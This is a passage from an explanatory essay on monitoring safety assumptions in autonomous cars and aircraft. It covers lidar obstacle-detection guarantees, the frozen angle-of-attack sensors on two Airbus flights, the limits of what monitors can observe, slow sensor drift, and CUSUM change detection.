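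Suppose the lidar sits 2.2 metres above the road, and three neighbouring beams would hit the empty road at 20, 22 and 25 metres. A box now stands 21 metres away.

1. The lowest beam hits the road at 20 metres, in front of the box.
2. The middle beam would hit the box 10 centimetres above the ground. The slope from the previous point is 10 centimetres over 1 metre, or about 6°.
3. The highest beam passes the front of the box at a height of 35 centimetres.

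If the box is 20 centimetres tall, only the middle beam hits it. The slope changes by 6°, so the algorithm may mistake the point for road. If the box is 40 centimetres tall, two beams hit its face, and the slope goes from 0° to 6° to 90°.

In the general proof, whenever two beams hit an upright face, the slope changes from 0° to some angle and then to 90°, so one of the two changes must be at least 45°, far above the threshold. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) had already derived this kind of bound, called a *detectability model*, which gives the minimum height at which the algorithm always detects an obstacle at a given distance. For the lidar on Waymo's cars, this height is less than half a metre everywhere within the sensor's 75-metre range.

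### From detectable height to a safe speed

The minimum height leads to a speed limit. Suppose the car must avoid every stationary obstacle at least 75 centimetres tall, which is the height Bansal and colleagues use for the back of a saloon car. The model gives the distance at which the algorithm is certain to detect such an obstacle. Subtracting a small margin leaves the stopping distance D that the car may use. If the car brakes at a m/s² after a delay of L seconds, it needs v·L + v²/2a metres to stop from speed v. The highest safe speed is therefore

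v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

In the simulation, a is 7.5 m/s² and L is 0.01 seconds, which gives a limit of 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h. The stopping distance at that speed is about 21 metres, even though the simulated lidar has a range of 100 metres. The beams spread apart with distance, so beyond about 21 metres the model can't guarantee that enough of them hit the obstacle.

The delay of 0.01 seconds is optimistic. The measured worst-case computing times of the detector and the decision module add up to about 0.048 seconds, which would lower the limit to 17.4 m/s. These times exclude the wait for the next lidar scan. If that wait added 0.1 seconds, the limit would be about 16.7 m/s.

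The guarantee also depends on several conditions about the sensor and the road.

- Every beam that hits something solid must return a strong enough signal. Fog, dust and rain can prevent this, and so can surfaces that are very reflective, absorbent or transparent.
- The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it. At 75 metres, the Waymo lidar needs a width of 17 centimetres.
- At least one beam must hit the ground in front of the obstacle. For the Waymo lidar, this excludes anything closer than 6.7 metres, which other sensors on the car would have to cover.

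Violations of the first condition are the most serious. Bansal and colleagues cite typical values at which haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. The simulated lidar would then reach 10 metres in haze and 1 metre in dense fog, and the safe speed would fall to about 12 m/s and 3.6 m/s. But the car can slow down only if it can determine its lidar's current range, a problem Bansal and colleagues leave to other research. A car that did not detect the haze would keep driving at up to 17.7 m/s with a detector range of 10 metres.

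The proof also covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. The full algorithm then groups the points and filters out noise, and an error in either step could in principle discard an obstacle that the proven step found.

### What the tests found

Bansal and colleagues first tested the detector on recordings from Waymo's cars. The 16 clear-weather scenes they picked at random contained 98,224 labelled obstacles. After they removed obstacles that were too close for the lidar or posed no risk of collision, 7,565 remained. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had found all of them. In 153 cases the label was larger than the real object or slightly out of place, and in 10 the detector had split one vehicle into two.

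Zero misses out of 7,565 cases is a good result, but many of these cases are the same vehicle in consecutive frames, so the number of independent tests is much smaller. The system's designers inspected the doubtful cases themselves. Because all the scenes had clear weather, the test provides little evidence about the weather most likely to cause failures.

In the second test, a simulated car drove towards a stationary vehicle while the researchers deleted that vehicle from the networks' output. They varied the speed from 5 to 40 m/s and the initial distance from 10 to 100 metres, and ran 2,400 simulations in total, a third of them with this fault. For comparison, they simulated a car that brakes fully from the start. The car with the safety layer had the same outcomes as this car below 17.71 m/s, but collided more often above that speed.

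This applies only to missed obstacles that stand still or move away from the car. If the network detects an obstacle but misjudges its speed, the safety layer does nothing. The layer also withdraws its brake command as soon as the network detects the obstacle, even if the car is still about to hit it. Bansal and colleagues defend withdrawing the command with the example of a deer that jumps into the road. Hitting the deer may be better than swerving into other vehicles, and a lidar detector cannot determine which is better.

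### Fewer needless stops, at the price of a new assumption

A safety layer that ignores lanes can brake for objects that aren't in the car's way. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, measured this in a simulator with an obstacle in the lane next to the car's. The driving network on its own finished the route in all 10 runs. With Perception Simplex as the safety layer, the car finished in only 1 of 10 runs, and in the other 9 it came to a full stop for an obstacle it would have passed safely.

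The new design, Synergistic Simplex, lets the two layers exchange information. The safety layer uses the network's estimate of the lane boundaries to decide how to react to an obstacle that the network has missed. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, only releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything further away. It finished 7 of the 10 runs, in about 15 seconds compared with 10.5 for the network alone. When the missed obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car crashed in all 10 runs with the network alone and in none with either safety design.

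In the other direction, the safety layer sends the driving software the obstacles it has found, so the software can plan a new route before the brakes come on. The network in the main experiment couldn't accept this information, so the researchers tested this part separately, with a different simulator and planner. The car got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs.

Safety engineers normally forbid a safety layer from relying on an unproven network, because an error in the network could then disable the layer meant to catch it. Bansal and colleagues allow it under a condition that they check on a graph of the software, where arrows show how information flows and therefore how faults can spread. The safety layer may use an output only if no path of arrows connects it to the function the layer protects. If that function is obstacle detection, the layer may use the output of lane detection, which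 neither feeds obstacle detection nor depends on it. It may not use the output of a preprocessing step that feeds obstacle detection, because one fault there could cause errors in both the network and its checker.

They argue that the guarantee therefore stays the same. If only obstacle detection fails, the car still brakes for a missed obstacle in its lane. If lane detection fails, the car might drift into oncoming traffic anyway, so they exclude that case from both designs' guarantees.

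This argument is weaker than it looks, because the proof about obstacles now also assumes correct lane detection. The speed theorem for Perception Simplex doesn't need that assumption. Below the speed limit, the car stops for a stationary truck that its network has missed, even if the lane estimate is wrong. In Synergistic Simplex, an error that places the truck in the neighbouring lane makes the car release the throttle instead of braking for an emergency stop.

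The 2026 paper's own formulas show how much this can matter. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error causes a dangerous driving decision by itself, f₂ the same for a missed obstacle, and f₃ the probability that a lane error misleads the safety layer. When both lane and obstacle detection fail, the probability of a dangerous decision is

- f₁ with Perception Simplex
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex
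- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no safety layer.

If f₁ is 0.3, f₂ is 0.8 and f₃ is 0.5, these come to 0.30, 0.58 and 0.86. Bansal and colleagues call the extra risk marginal, which is true only if f₃ is small or the two failures rarely coincide.

The graph shows that neither output is computed from the other, but it doesn't show how often they fail together, as the two sensors can in fog. In the experiment, a single network produced both the lane estimate and the obstacle detections from the same camera and lidar data. The researchers assumed that every sensor worked, ran all the tests in clear daylight and injected faults only into obstacle detection. Low sun shining into the camera could make both outputs wrong at once, and the safety layer might then release the throttle when it should brake for a truck.

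## Two frozen sensors that outvoted a working one

Ice caused this kind of shared failure on two Airbus flights. XL Airways Germany 888T crashed near Perpignan in November 2008, and Lufthansa 1829 dived about 4,000 feet after leaving Bilbao in November 2014. On both aircraft, two of the three sensors froze at nearly the same reading while the third kept working, and the flight computers relied on the frozen pair.

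Neither case involves a formal proof, so the connection to formal guarantees is by analogy. The flight computers compared the three sensors to find a faulty one. That comparison is a runtime monitor, and it relied on its own assumption that faulty sensors do not agree with one another.

### How the computers compare three readings

The sensors measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Lift increases with this angle up to a critical value, beyond which the aircraft stalls and loses lift. Each sensor is a small vane on the outside of the fuselage that turns with the airflow. An air data unit converts the vane's position into an angle for the flight computers.

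The interim report of Germany's accident investigation bureau, BFU (2015), explains how the Lufthansa aircraft, an A321, used this angle to prevent stalls. Above a threshold called AlphaProt, the pilot's sidestick sets a target angle. If the pilot releases the stick, the computers lower the nose until the measured angle is back at AlphaProt. If the pilot pulls the stick all the way back, they let the angle rise only as far as a higher threshold, AlphaMax. Both thresholds fall as the aircraft's Mach number (its speed relative to the speed of sound) rises.

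The computers also average the three angles and reject any unit whose angle differs from the average by more than a set limit. Suppose the readings are 4.5, 4.5 and 1.5 degrees and the limit is 1.8 degrees, a figure invented for this example. The average is 3.5, so the first two readings are 1 degree away from it, the third is 2 degrees away, and the computers reject the third unit. When two readings agree, the third is twice as far from the average, so it exceeds the limit first even if it is correct.

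As long as units 1 and 2 both pass this check, the computers use only those two to control the aircraft and use unit 3 only for comparison.

The method works if sensors fail one at a time, or fail in different ways. The restart algorithm of the Boeing 777 near Perth relied on a similar assumption, since it allowed for at most one fault. Ice breaks the method's assumption because a frozen vane keeps its last correct reading, so two vanes that freeze a minute apart in steady flight show nearly the same angle.

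Sensors affected by a shared cause don't always agree. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau describes an aircraft on which water trapped by blocked drain holes distorted the airspeed readings of all three measuring systems at various times. The aircraft's monitoring detected this, disconnected the autopilot and raised several alerts.

### Perpignan, 2008

The BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, published its report, *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage (66)*, in 2010. Albright reproduces its narrative and findings on a website for pilots. The aircraft, an A320, was due to return to its owner at the end of a lease, and the crew was flying a programme of checks. Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the sensors, and water had entered two of them. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the report,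 a heater warms the vane but not the inside of the sensor.

The water froze while the aircraft was in level flight at 32,000 feet. Vanes 1 and 2 stopped within about two minutes of each other, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. The BEA found that the aircraft's monitoring gave no warning because the vanes had stuck almost simultaneously and at nearly the same angle.

About forty minutes later the crew tested the stall protection by slowing down to trigger it. Their screens showed the speeds at which it should act, which the computers calculated from the angle of attack. Because the measured angle was stuck, the displayed speeds fell in proportion to the aircraft's own speed, so the aircraft never reached them.

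At 99 knots and about 2,900 feet, the working sensor set off the stall warning. The captain applied full thrust and pushed the nose down. But while the aircraft was slowing, the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, fully nose-up, and it stayed there when the computers dropped to a simpler control mode. The stabiliser and the thrust together pitched the nose up to 57 degrees. The aircraft crashed into the sea about a minute after the warning, and all seven people on board died.

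Ice was only one cause of this crash. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the Airbus manual for such tests sets a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and requires the crew to review the expected minimum speeds and decide beforehand how they will stop the test. This crew began at about 4,000 feet without reviewing the speeds.

### Bilbao, 2014

The Lufthansa aircraft took off in the rain with 109 people on board and all three sensors working. About eight minutes later, at 19,500 feet and −35°C, sensors 1 and 2 froze one after the other. The computers went on using an angle of about 4.5 degrees, which was harmless at first because AlphaProt was above that angle.

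As the aircraft climbed and its Mach number rose, AlphaProt fell towards the frozen reading. The commander saw the warning band on his speed display rise unusually fast. The co-pilot reduced the rate of climb to let the aircraft accelerate. That is a sensible response to low speed, but accelerating raises the Mach number, which lowers the AlphaProt threshold further.

At 08:03:52 he disconnected the autopilot, when AlphaProt was 4.2 degrees. With the autopilot on, the protection would not have activated until the angle was one degree above AlphaProt, but in manual flight it activated at once. The computers lowered the nose to reduce the angle, but the reading from the frozen sensors could not change. The co-pilot pulled back up to three quarters of the way, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The commander took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off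 at about 27,000 feet.

The computers rejected sensor 3, the healthy one, only at 08:04:54, a minute after the dive began. They were already ignoring it for control, so the frozen pair didn't need to outvote it to cause the dive. The rejection mattered later, because the crew found a fault message that named sensor 3.

For almost an hour the commander had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level. The crew confirmed their airspeed from the aircraft's pitch and engine power. They found no procedure in the handbook for their situation, and exchanged text messages with the airline's technicians, who suggested looking at the three angles and, if necessary, switching off unit 3. The crew switched it off at 08:36, saw no change, and switched it back on.

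The technicians then studied the angles and wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. They proposed switching off both units, and a few minutes later suggested that switching off unit 2 alone might be enough. At 08:59 the crew switched off unit 2. The computers had already rejected unit 3, so they now had only one left and changed to "alternate law", a control mode with fewer automatic protections. The stall protection switched off, the autopilot worked again, and the aircraft landed safely 50 minutes later.

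The remaining unit, number 1, was still frozen. The crew recovered by disabling the function that depended on the angle, without giving the computers a correct value for it.

### What Airbus and the regulators changed

In December 2014 Airbus issued an emergency procedure, and the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) made it mandatory the next day. If the protection lowers the nose without cause, pilots must switch off two of the three air data units. Airbus warned that even pulling the stick fully back might not stop the dive. A full pull commands AlphaMax, but at a high enough Mach number AlphaMax falls below the frozen reading, so the computers keep lowering the nose despite the pull.

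The danger was already partly known. *A320 OEB Blocked AOA probes* (2012), a post on a pilots' forum that appears to copy an Airbus bulletin, describes a flight on which all the vanes blocked during the climb and the protection activated as the Mach number rose. Thales, which made the sensors themselves, says in its statement *Clarifications regarding "Angle Of Attack" (AOA) probes* that EASA ordered airlines that month to remove the conical plates fitted around them.

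Regulators also ordered changes to the equipment. EASA's *AD 2015-0135R3* requires airlines to replace certain sensors and lets them drop the emergency procedure for some combinations of sensors and flight computers. A rule published by the US Department of Transportation requires new flight computers with improved monitoring to detect blocked sensors, even when several are blocked at once.

### When two runs look the same

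The readings 4.5, 4.5 and 1.5 degrees fit both a flight in which the true angle is 4.5 and sensor 3 is wrong, and one in which the true angle is 1.5 and the other two sensors are frozen. A program that receives only these three numbers has to give the same answer in both cases.

The argument is general. Write obs(r) for everything the monitor receives during a run r, and M for the monitor, which turns that record into a verdict. If run r satisfies the assumption, run s violates it, and obs(r) = obs(s), then

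M(obs(r)) = M(obs(s))

The monitor either raises a false alarm in r or misses the violation in s. A faster computer, a longer proof or a trained neural network cannot change this, because the equation holds for every M. A monitor that makes random choices does no better, because it raises the alarm with the same probability in both runs.

The monitor can distinguish the two runs only if it receives different data. On the Lufthansa flight, vanes 1 and 2 reported constant angles for several minutes while the aircraft climbed, accelerated and began a turn, which would have moved a healthy vane. Technicians on the ground worked out the fault from those angles. The violation was therefore observable from the aircraft's data, but the check compared the sensors only with one another. The car with the faulty perception network is worse off because it has no other record of the true gap.

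Real sensors are slightly inaccurate, so the argument applies as long as the records of r and s differ by no more than the permitted error. A slow fault can therefore go undetected (see the section on slow drift).

### Faults that a later event reveals

Some faults are invisible when they happen but show up afterwards. In his lecture notes, Bollig calls a fault *diagnosable* if an observer who sees only part of the system always finds out eventually. In symbols,

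G(φ → F Kₐ P φ)

Here φ means that the fault is occurring, G means "at every moment", F "at some later time" and P "at some earlier time". Kₐ means "observer *a* knows that", where *a* knows something if it is true in every run compatible with what *a* has seen. So the formula means "whenever the fault occurs, the observer will later know that it occurred".

In Bollig's example, a healthy system emits the symbol *p* forever. An error can occur at any step, but the observer cannot see it and still receives *p*. The symbol *r* appears only after an error, which is the opposite of what it meant in the first section's example. Three versions of the system differ in what follows the error.

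| After the error, the observer sees | Diagnosable? | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| *p* once more, then *r* forever | Yes | Two steps |
| *p* for some finite time, then *r* forever | Yes | No limit |
| *p* forever | No | – |

In the last version, a faulty run and a healthy one look identical for ever, so the argument above applies. In the middle version, the observer always detects the error eventually, but for any deadline there is a run in which it does so too late. A fallback depends on detecting the error by a deadline, so the useful property for safety is the stricter one, which puts a fixed limit on the delay.

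In runtime verification, a property is usually called *monitorable* if, whatever the monitor has seen so far, some continuation would allow a verdict of "true" or "false". This is a weaker requirement than diagnosability. Suppose *r* follows some errors but not others. The property "no error ever occurs" is monitorable because the monitor could always see *r* later, but the errors that never produce *r* are not diagnosable.

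The frozen vanes resemble the version with no limit on the wait. In steady cruise the healthy vane hardly moves either, so the three readings continue to agree and the fault shows only when the true angle changes. At Perpignan the stall warning came about forty minutes after the vanes froze, and on the Lufthansa flight the computers detected a disagreement after about eight minutes. That disagreement showed only that some sensor was wrong, not which one.

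### Using assumptions to get a verdict

An assumption about the system can settle a question that the observations alone leave open. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) presents a monitor that considers only the runs that fit both the observations and the assumption. It gives the three verdicts described in the first section, here called "satisfied", "violated" and "unknown". It gives a fourth, "out-of-model", when no run fits both, which means the assumption is false.

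Suppose the property is "sensors 1 and 2 are healthy" and the readings are 4.5, 4.5 and 1.5. Without an assumption, the verdict is "unknown". If the monitor assumes that at most one sensor is faulty, sensor 3 must be the faulty one, and the verdict becomes "satisfied". The Airbus computers in effect reached this conclusion, and it was false. If the readings were 4.5, 3 and 1.5 instead, at least two sensors would have to be wrong, so the verdict would be "out-of-model". The monitor can therefore detect that its assumption has failed, but only when the readings are inconsistent with that assumption.

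In an example from the paper, a monitor can see event *a* but not event *b*. The property requires an *a* within the first ten units of time and no *b* within the first twenty, so the monitor can never confirm it from observations alone. If we assume that no *b* occurs within ten units after any *a*, a monitor that sees an *a* at time 0 and another at time 10 can report "satisfied" at time 10, because the assumption rules out any *b* until time 20.

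If *a* means that a sensor passes a self-test, *b* means that it freezes, and time is measured in minutes, then the assumption is that a sensor that passes its test won't freeze for ten minutes. If the vane freezes at minute 15 anyway, the verdict from minute 10 is wrong. No observation contradicts it, because the assumption is about freezing, which the monitor cannot observe.

Support for such an assumption has to come from elsewhere, for example laboratory tests, physics or service records. After the Lufthansa flight, several sources gave the BFU analyses of how often sensors had reported suspiciously constant values. The analyses used different methods that the BFU did not fully know, and it left the probability of a similar incident to the rest of the investigation. The sensors' manufacturer examined all three with the BFU present and found no contamination, damage or defect to explain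 the blockage. So engineers had no known defect to remove that would make the old assumption true again.

### Remedies and their costs

All three sensors on the Lufthansa aircraft had the same part number, which suggests using different designs, since they are less likely to fail together. Replacing one sensor would not be enough, because the other two could still freeze together and outvote it. Engineers would need three different designs, or a rule that gives less weight to agreement between sensors of the same design. Airlines would have to certify, stock and maintain more kinds of part. Different instruments also respond a little differently to the same air, so the comparison would need a wider limit, which would let larger errors pass. Sensors of any design that measure the outside air would still be exposed to the same rain and cold.

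A physical cross-check compares the angle of attack with other quantities that depend on it. The A320 at Perpignan had such a check. One set of computers calculated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, and another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel used. In level flight at a fixed angle and flap setting, lift is proportional to the square of the airspeed. If the aircraft slows from 250 to 200 knots and the angle appears not to change, the first calculation gives a weight 36% lower, although the aircraft has burned hardly any fuel. The two results diverged on the flight, and a message to check the weight appeared on a cockpit display, but the crew didn't notice it.

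This check needs no new sensor, but its results are rough. Turns, turbulence and a wrong take-off weight also make the two figures differ, so it needs a wide tolerance and a delay before it raises an alarm. A test for vanes that stay constant too long can also give false alarms in steady cruise, when a healthy vane barely moves. Even a correct alarm helps only if the crew sees and understands it. On the flight with the blocked drains, engine alerts pushed the message about disagreeing air data off the screen. ATSB (2019) also found that this message doesn't show whether the airspeed or the angle of attack readings disagree, which could lead a crew to the wrong diagnosis.

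An active test changes the system on purpose to see whether the measurements respond. If the pilots change speed in level flight, a working vane turns and a frozen one doesn't, so the test distinguishes two runs that looked the same before. The low-speed check at Perpignan was an active test of the protection, and it exposed the fault by stalling the aircraft. Such a test needs enough height to recover, good visibility and agreed conditions for stopping, and it uses fuel and time. A sensor can also fail after passing the test. The Lufthansa sensors froze eight minutes into the flight, so they would have passed any test before take-off.

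The last option is to design the system so that its safety proof does not depend on the assumption. The argument about identical records limits this option too, because a controller, like a monitor, can respond only to what it receives. If the angle really is too high and the pilot is pulling back, the safe command is to lower the nose. If the reading is frozen and the pilot is pulling back to stop a dive, lowering the nose is dangerous. The computers must issue the same command when they receive the same readings, so if no command is safe in both situations, no proof can cover both.

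Designers can then give the decision to someone with more information, as alternate law roughly does. Pilots can compare pitch, engine power and speed, as the Lufthansa crew did, and the frozen angle no longer lowers the nose, but the aircraft loses its automatic protection against stalling for the rest of the flight. On a British Airways A320 approaching Heathrow, a failed air data unit triggered a stall warning and the crew flew on in alternate law. Aero Corner's *An Air Data Failure Set Off Stall Warnings* quotes the British investigators, who report a second stall warning at 3,000 feet and a potentially abrupt recovery manoeuvre.

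## Slow drift that passes every single check

The Airbus computers compared three sensors at the same moment, and the water tank's monitor compares each reading with the one before it. A gradual change can get past both kinds of check because each comparison finds only a small difference. A car's brakes are hardly worse today than yesterday, but after a year of wear the car may no longer stop in the distance its proof assumes. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, lists sensor drift and degraded actuators among the faults that can invalidate the assumptions behind an action. It adds that monitoring gives limited protection when it detects a deviation too late.

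### An aircraft that changes speed gradually

Mitsch and Platzer illustrate the problem with two aircraft in their 2018 paper. The controlled aircraft flies at a constant speed of 1 and can either go straight or enter a circle. The other aircraft, the intruder, flies straight, and the proof assumes that its speed never changes. The intruder's true speed is 0.5, and a sensor measures it with an error of at most Δ = 0.1. (The example has no units.)

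As with the water tank's inaccurate level sensor, the controller must allow for the error, so it may fly straight only if doing so is safe for every speed within 0.1 of the reading. Suppose the intruder is 4 units ahead and 4.5 to the left, flying towards the controlled aircraft's path at right angles to it. The paper's condition for flying straight reduces to v < 0.7, where v is the intruder's speed. The controller may therefore fly straight if the reading is 0.5, since the true speed is at most 0.6, but not if it is 0.65, since the true speed could be 0.75.

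Mitsch and Platzer require engineers to prove that if the invariant holds for every value within a tolerance Δ of the current reading, then after any control cycle it also holds for every value within Δ of the next reading. A monitor can then safely accept errors up to Δ, because the proof already covers them.

The monitor also has to check that the intruder's speed is constant. It accepts two consecutive readings if a single speed could explain both. Each reading can be off by up to Δ = 0.1, so the monitor accepts any two that differ by at most 2Δ, or 0.2.

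In the paper's example, the readings from step 0 to step 5 scatter around the true speed, and the monitor rightly accepts them. The true speed then drifts. The monitor accepts steps 6 and 7 and raises an alarm only at step 8, when two neighbouring readings differ by more than 0.2. The table below uses invented readings to show how this can happen.

| Step | Reading | Difference from previous reading | Speeds that fit this reading | Speeds that fit every reading from step 3 |
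|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.45 | – | 0.35 to 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.48 to 0.68 | 0.48 to 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.42 to 0.62 | 0.48 to 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.58 to 0.78 | none |
| 7 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.75 to 0.95 | none |
| 8 | 1.08 | 0.23 | 0.98 to 1.18 | none |

If the intruder changes speed slowly enough, the alarm never comes. Over n accepted steps the readings can move by 2Δ each time, which is 2Δn in total, and the first and last readings can each be wrong by Δ. The true speed can therefore have changed by as much as

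2Δn + 2Δ = 2Δ(n + 1)

After nine steps the bound on the deviation is 2.0, four times the intruder's original speed, and it keeps growing for as long as the flight lasts. A controller could stay safe by reserving a margin for the whole deviation, but Mitsch and Platzer note that such a margin inhibits motion. With a reading of 0.5 after nine steps, the controller would have to allow for speeds up to 2.5, and in the example it could no longer fly straight.

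### Keeping the whole history

The drift can be caught by checking the readings together, as in the last column of the table. The readings at steps 3 and 4 fit a constant speed only between 0.48 and 0.55. The reading at step 6 requires a speed of at least 0.58, so no constant speed fits all the readings, and a monitor that stores them can raise the alarm two steps earlier.

The monitor doesn't have to store every reading. Mitsch and Platzer's *rolling state estimator* keeps only two numbers, l and u, which say how far below and above the latest reading the true value can lie. For a constant speed it updates them as follows, where r₀ is the previous reading, r the new one, and l₀ and u₀ the previous limits:

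l = max(−Δ, r₀ − r + l₀)

u = min(Δ, r₀ − r + u₀)

At step 3, l is −0.1 and u is 0.1. At step 4 the reading rises from 0.45 to 0.58, so l becomes the larger of −0.1 and −0.23, and u becomes the smaller of 0.1 and −0.03. The true speed therefore lies between 0.58 − 0.10 = 0.48 and 0.58 − 0.03 = 0.55, as in the table. When l exceeds u, no speed satisfies both limits and the monitor raises an alarm.

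This limits how much drift can go unnoticed. All the readings must now lie within 0.2 of one another, so the true speed can vary by at most 0.4, however long the flight lasts. The limit is usually much tighter, because random sensor errors narrow the range. The narrower range also lets the controller use a smaller margin. At step 4, the latest reading alone allows a speed of up to 0.68, but earlier readings rule out anything above 0.55.

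The method also works for quantities that change, because the estimator can shift the range by the change the model predicts. Suppose a level sensor in the water tank may be off by 0.1 litres, and an unnoticed trickle adds 0.05 litres in every control cycle. The pairwise check lets the change between neighbouring readings differ from the prediction by 0.2 litres, so it could accept the trickle until the tank overflows. The rolling monitor raises an alarm by the ninth cycle, when the trickle has added 0.45 litres.

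Mitsch and Platzer prove that the rolling monitor also preserves the invariant, but the theorem assumes that the sensors stay within their specification. If the sensor's error grows in step with the intruder's speed, so that the sensor keeps reporting about 0.5, the readings look perfect and both monitors accept them. Mitsch and Platzer leave such faults to sensor fusion, which combines several sensors to detect and correct outliers. Sensor fusion can fail when several sensors go wrong together, as the frozen vanes showed. Mitsch and Platzer's simulations drew a fresh random sensor error at every step, so only the theorem and the worked example support the claim that the rolling monitor handles drift.

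### An alarm threshold below what the proof assumes

A tolerance is dangerous when engineers put it in the monitor but leave it out of the proof. The engineers computed the braking car's recoverable region for brakes that deliver at least 6 m/s², so at 20 m/s the car may come as close as 33.3 metres to an obstacle before it brakes. Suppose the car can also estimate, from the slight slip of its wheels in normal driving, how hard it could brake. The estimates are noisy, so to avoid false alarms the engineers set the alarm to go off only below 4 m/s².

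If the available deceleration has fallen to just above 4 m/s², the car needs almost 50 metres to stop. It still starts braking 33.3 metres from the obstacle, so it hits the obstacle at about 11.5 m/s. The monitor applies its rule correctly and raises no alarm.

On a sudden patch of ice, the deceleration drops from 6 to below 4 m/s² almost at once, and the alarm follows quickly. If ice builds up gradually and the deceleration falls by 0.05 m/s² every second, the car takes 40 seconds to go from 6 to 4 and covers 800 metres in that time. At a tenth of that rate, it takes 400 seconds and covers 8 kilometres. A slower drift leaves more time for an obstacle to appear while the car has neither a valid proof nor an alarm.

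This car fails the second of the four questions, which requires the proof to hold for every environment the monitor accepts. In symbols, M ⊆ A, where M is the set the monitor accepts and A is the set the proof covers. Here M contains every deceleration of 4 or more, but A contains only those of 6 or more. A monitor derived from the proof, like the water tank's, satisfies the rule by construction, but a threshold chosen to limit false alarms often doesn't.

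Raising the alarm threshold to 6 would not fully fix this, because a noisy estimate can be 6.2 when the true figure is 5.9. The proof has to use a figure lower than the threshold. Suppose the alarm goes off when the estimate falls below 5, the estimate is wrong by at most 0.3, the alarm takes at most 2 seconds to go off, and the deceleration falls by at most 0.05 m/s² per second. When the alarm goes off, the true figure is at least 5 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 4.6. Stopping takes nearly 5 more seconds, during which the deceleration can fall by another 0.25. A proof for 4.3 m/s² covers all of this and requires a gap of 46.5 metres at 20 m/s.

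This requires 13 metres of extra distance and a new assumption about the environment, a limit on how fast the road can ice over. If the road ices over faster than that, the deceleration could fall below 4.3 before the car has stopped.

### Adding up small deviations

The rolling monitor needs a hard limit on the sensor's error. Many sensors have none, because their errors are usually small but occasionally large. Statisticians faced the same problem in factories, where a machine slowly goes out of adjustment while each product still passes inspection. In 1954 E. S. Page published a method for detecting this, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), which Bourazas (2026) describes in the university lecture slides *Statistical Process Control*.

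CUSUM keeps a running total of how far the readings lie above normal. Let zₙ be the distance of reading n from its normal average, in standard deviations (a measure of the usual scatter). The total is

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + zₙ − k)

and the alarm goes off when Sₙ exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting the allowance k makes the total sink during normal operation, when the average of zₙ is zero. If the average rises above k, the total climbs. Resetting negative totals to zero stops a long good spell from building up a credit that would hide a later change. To detect a shift of δ standard deviations, the best choice of k is δ/2.

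*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, applies CUSUM to fifteen random numbers. The first seven have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and from the eighth on the average is about 56.5. A check on single values, with the usual limits of three standard deviations, would raise an alarm below 35 or above 65, and all fifteen values are within that range. The highest, 60.7, came before the change. CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 has a total of 0.14 after the seventh value and continues as follows.

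| Number | Value | Standard deviations above 50 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The alarm comes at the twelfth value, the fifth after the change. CUSUM is less reliable for estimating when the change happened. The usual estimate is the value just after the total was last zero. Here that is the second value, which is six too early. Such an estimate can mislead an engineer who wants to know which decisions relied on a false assumption.

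### What a quicker alarm costs

The same chapter gives the average number of readings before an alarm. When the shift is zero, this is the average number of readings between false alarms.

| Shift in standard deviations | Check on single readings | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM detects small shifts much sooner than a single-reading check and raises fewer false alarms. The single-reading check is slightly quicker for large shifts, so engineers often run both.

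Raising the threshold h slows detection, but by a much smaller factor than it reduces false alarms. According to Bourazas, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 that watches for shifts in one direction needs a threshold of 2.85 for one false alarm per 100 readings and 5.07 for one per 1,000. By his approximation, this tenfold reduction in false alarms raises the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from about 6 readings to 10.5.

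This logarithmic trade-off is a general limit. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that in 1971 he defined the delay of a detector by the worst case, over every moment at which the change could happen and every set of readings before it. If a detector raises one false alarm per γ readings on average, and γ is large, its worst-case average delay cannot be much shorter than

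ln γ / D

where D is the average evidence that each reading gives about the change. CUSUM comes close to this limit, and a later proof showed that it is exactly optimal when the engineers know how the readings behave before and after the change.

For normally distributed readings, D = δ²/2, so a shift half as large takes about four times as long to detect. This roughly matches the table, where detection takes 10.4 readings for a shift of one standard deviation and 38 for half of one. Slow change is hard to detect because early on it is only a tiny shift, and the readings contain almost no evidence of it.

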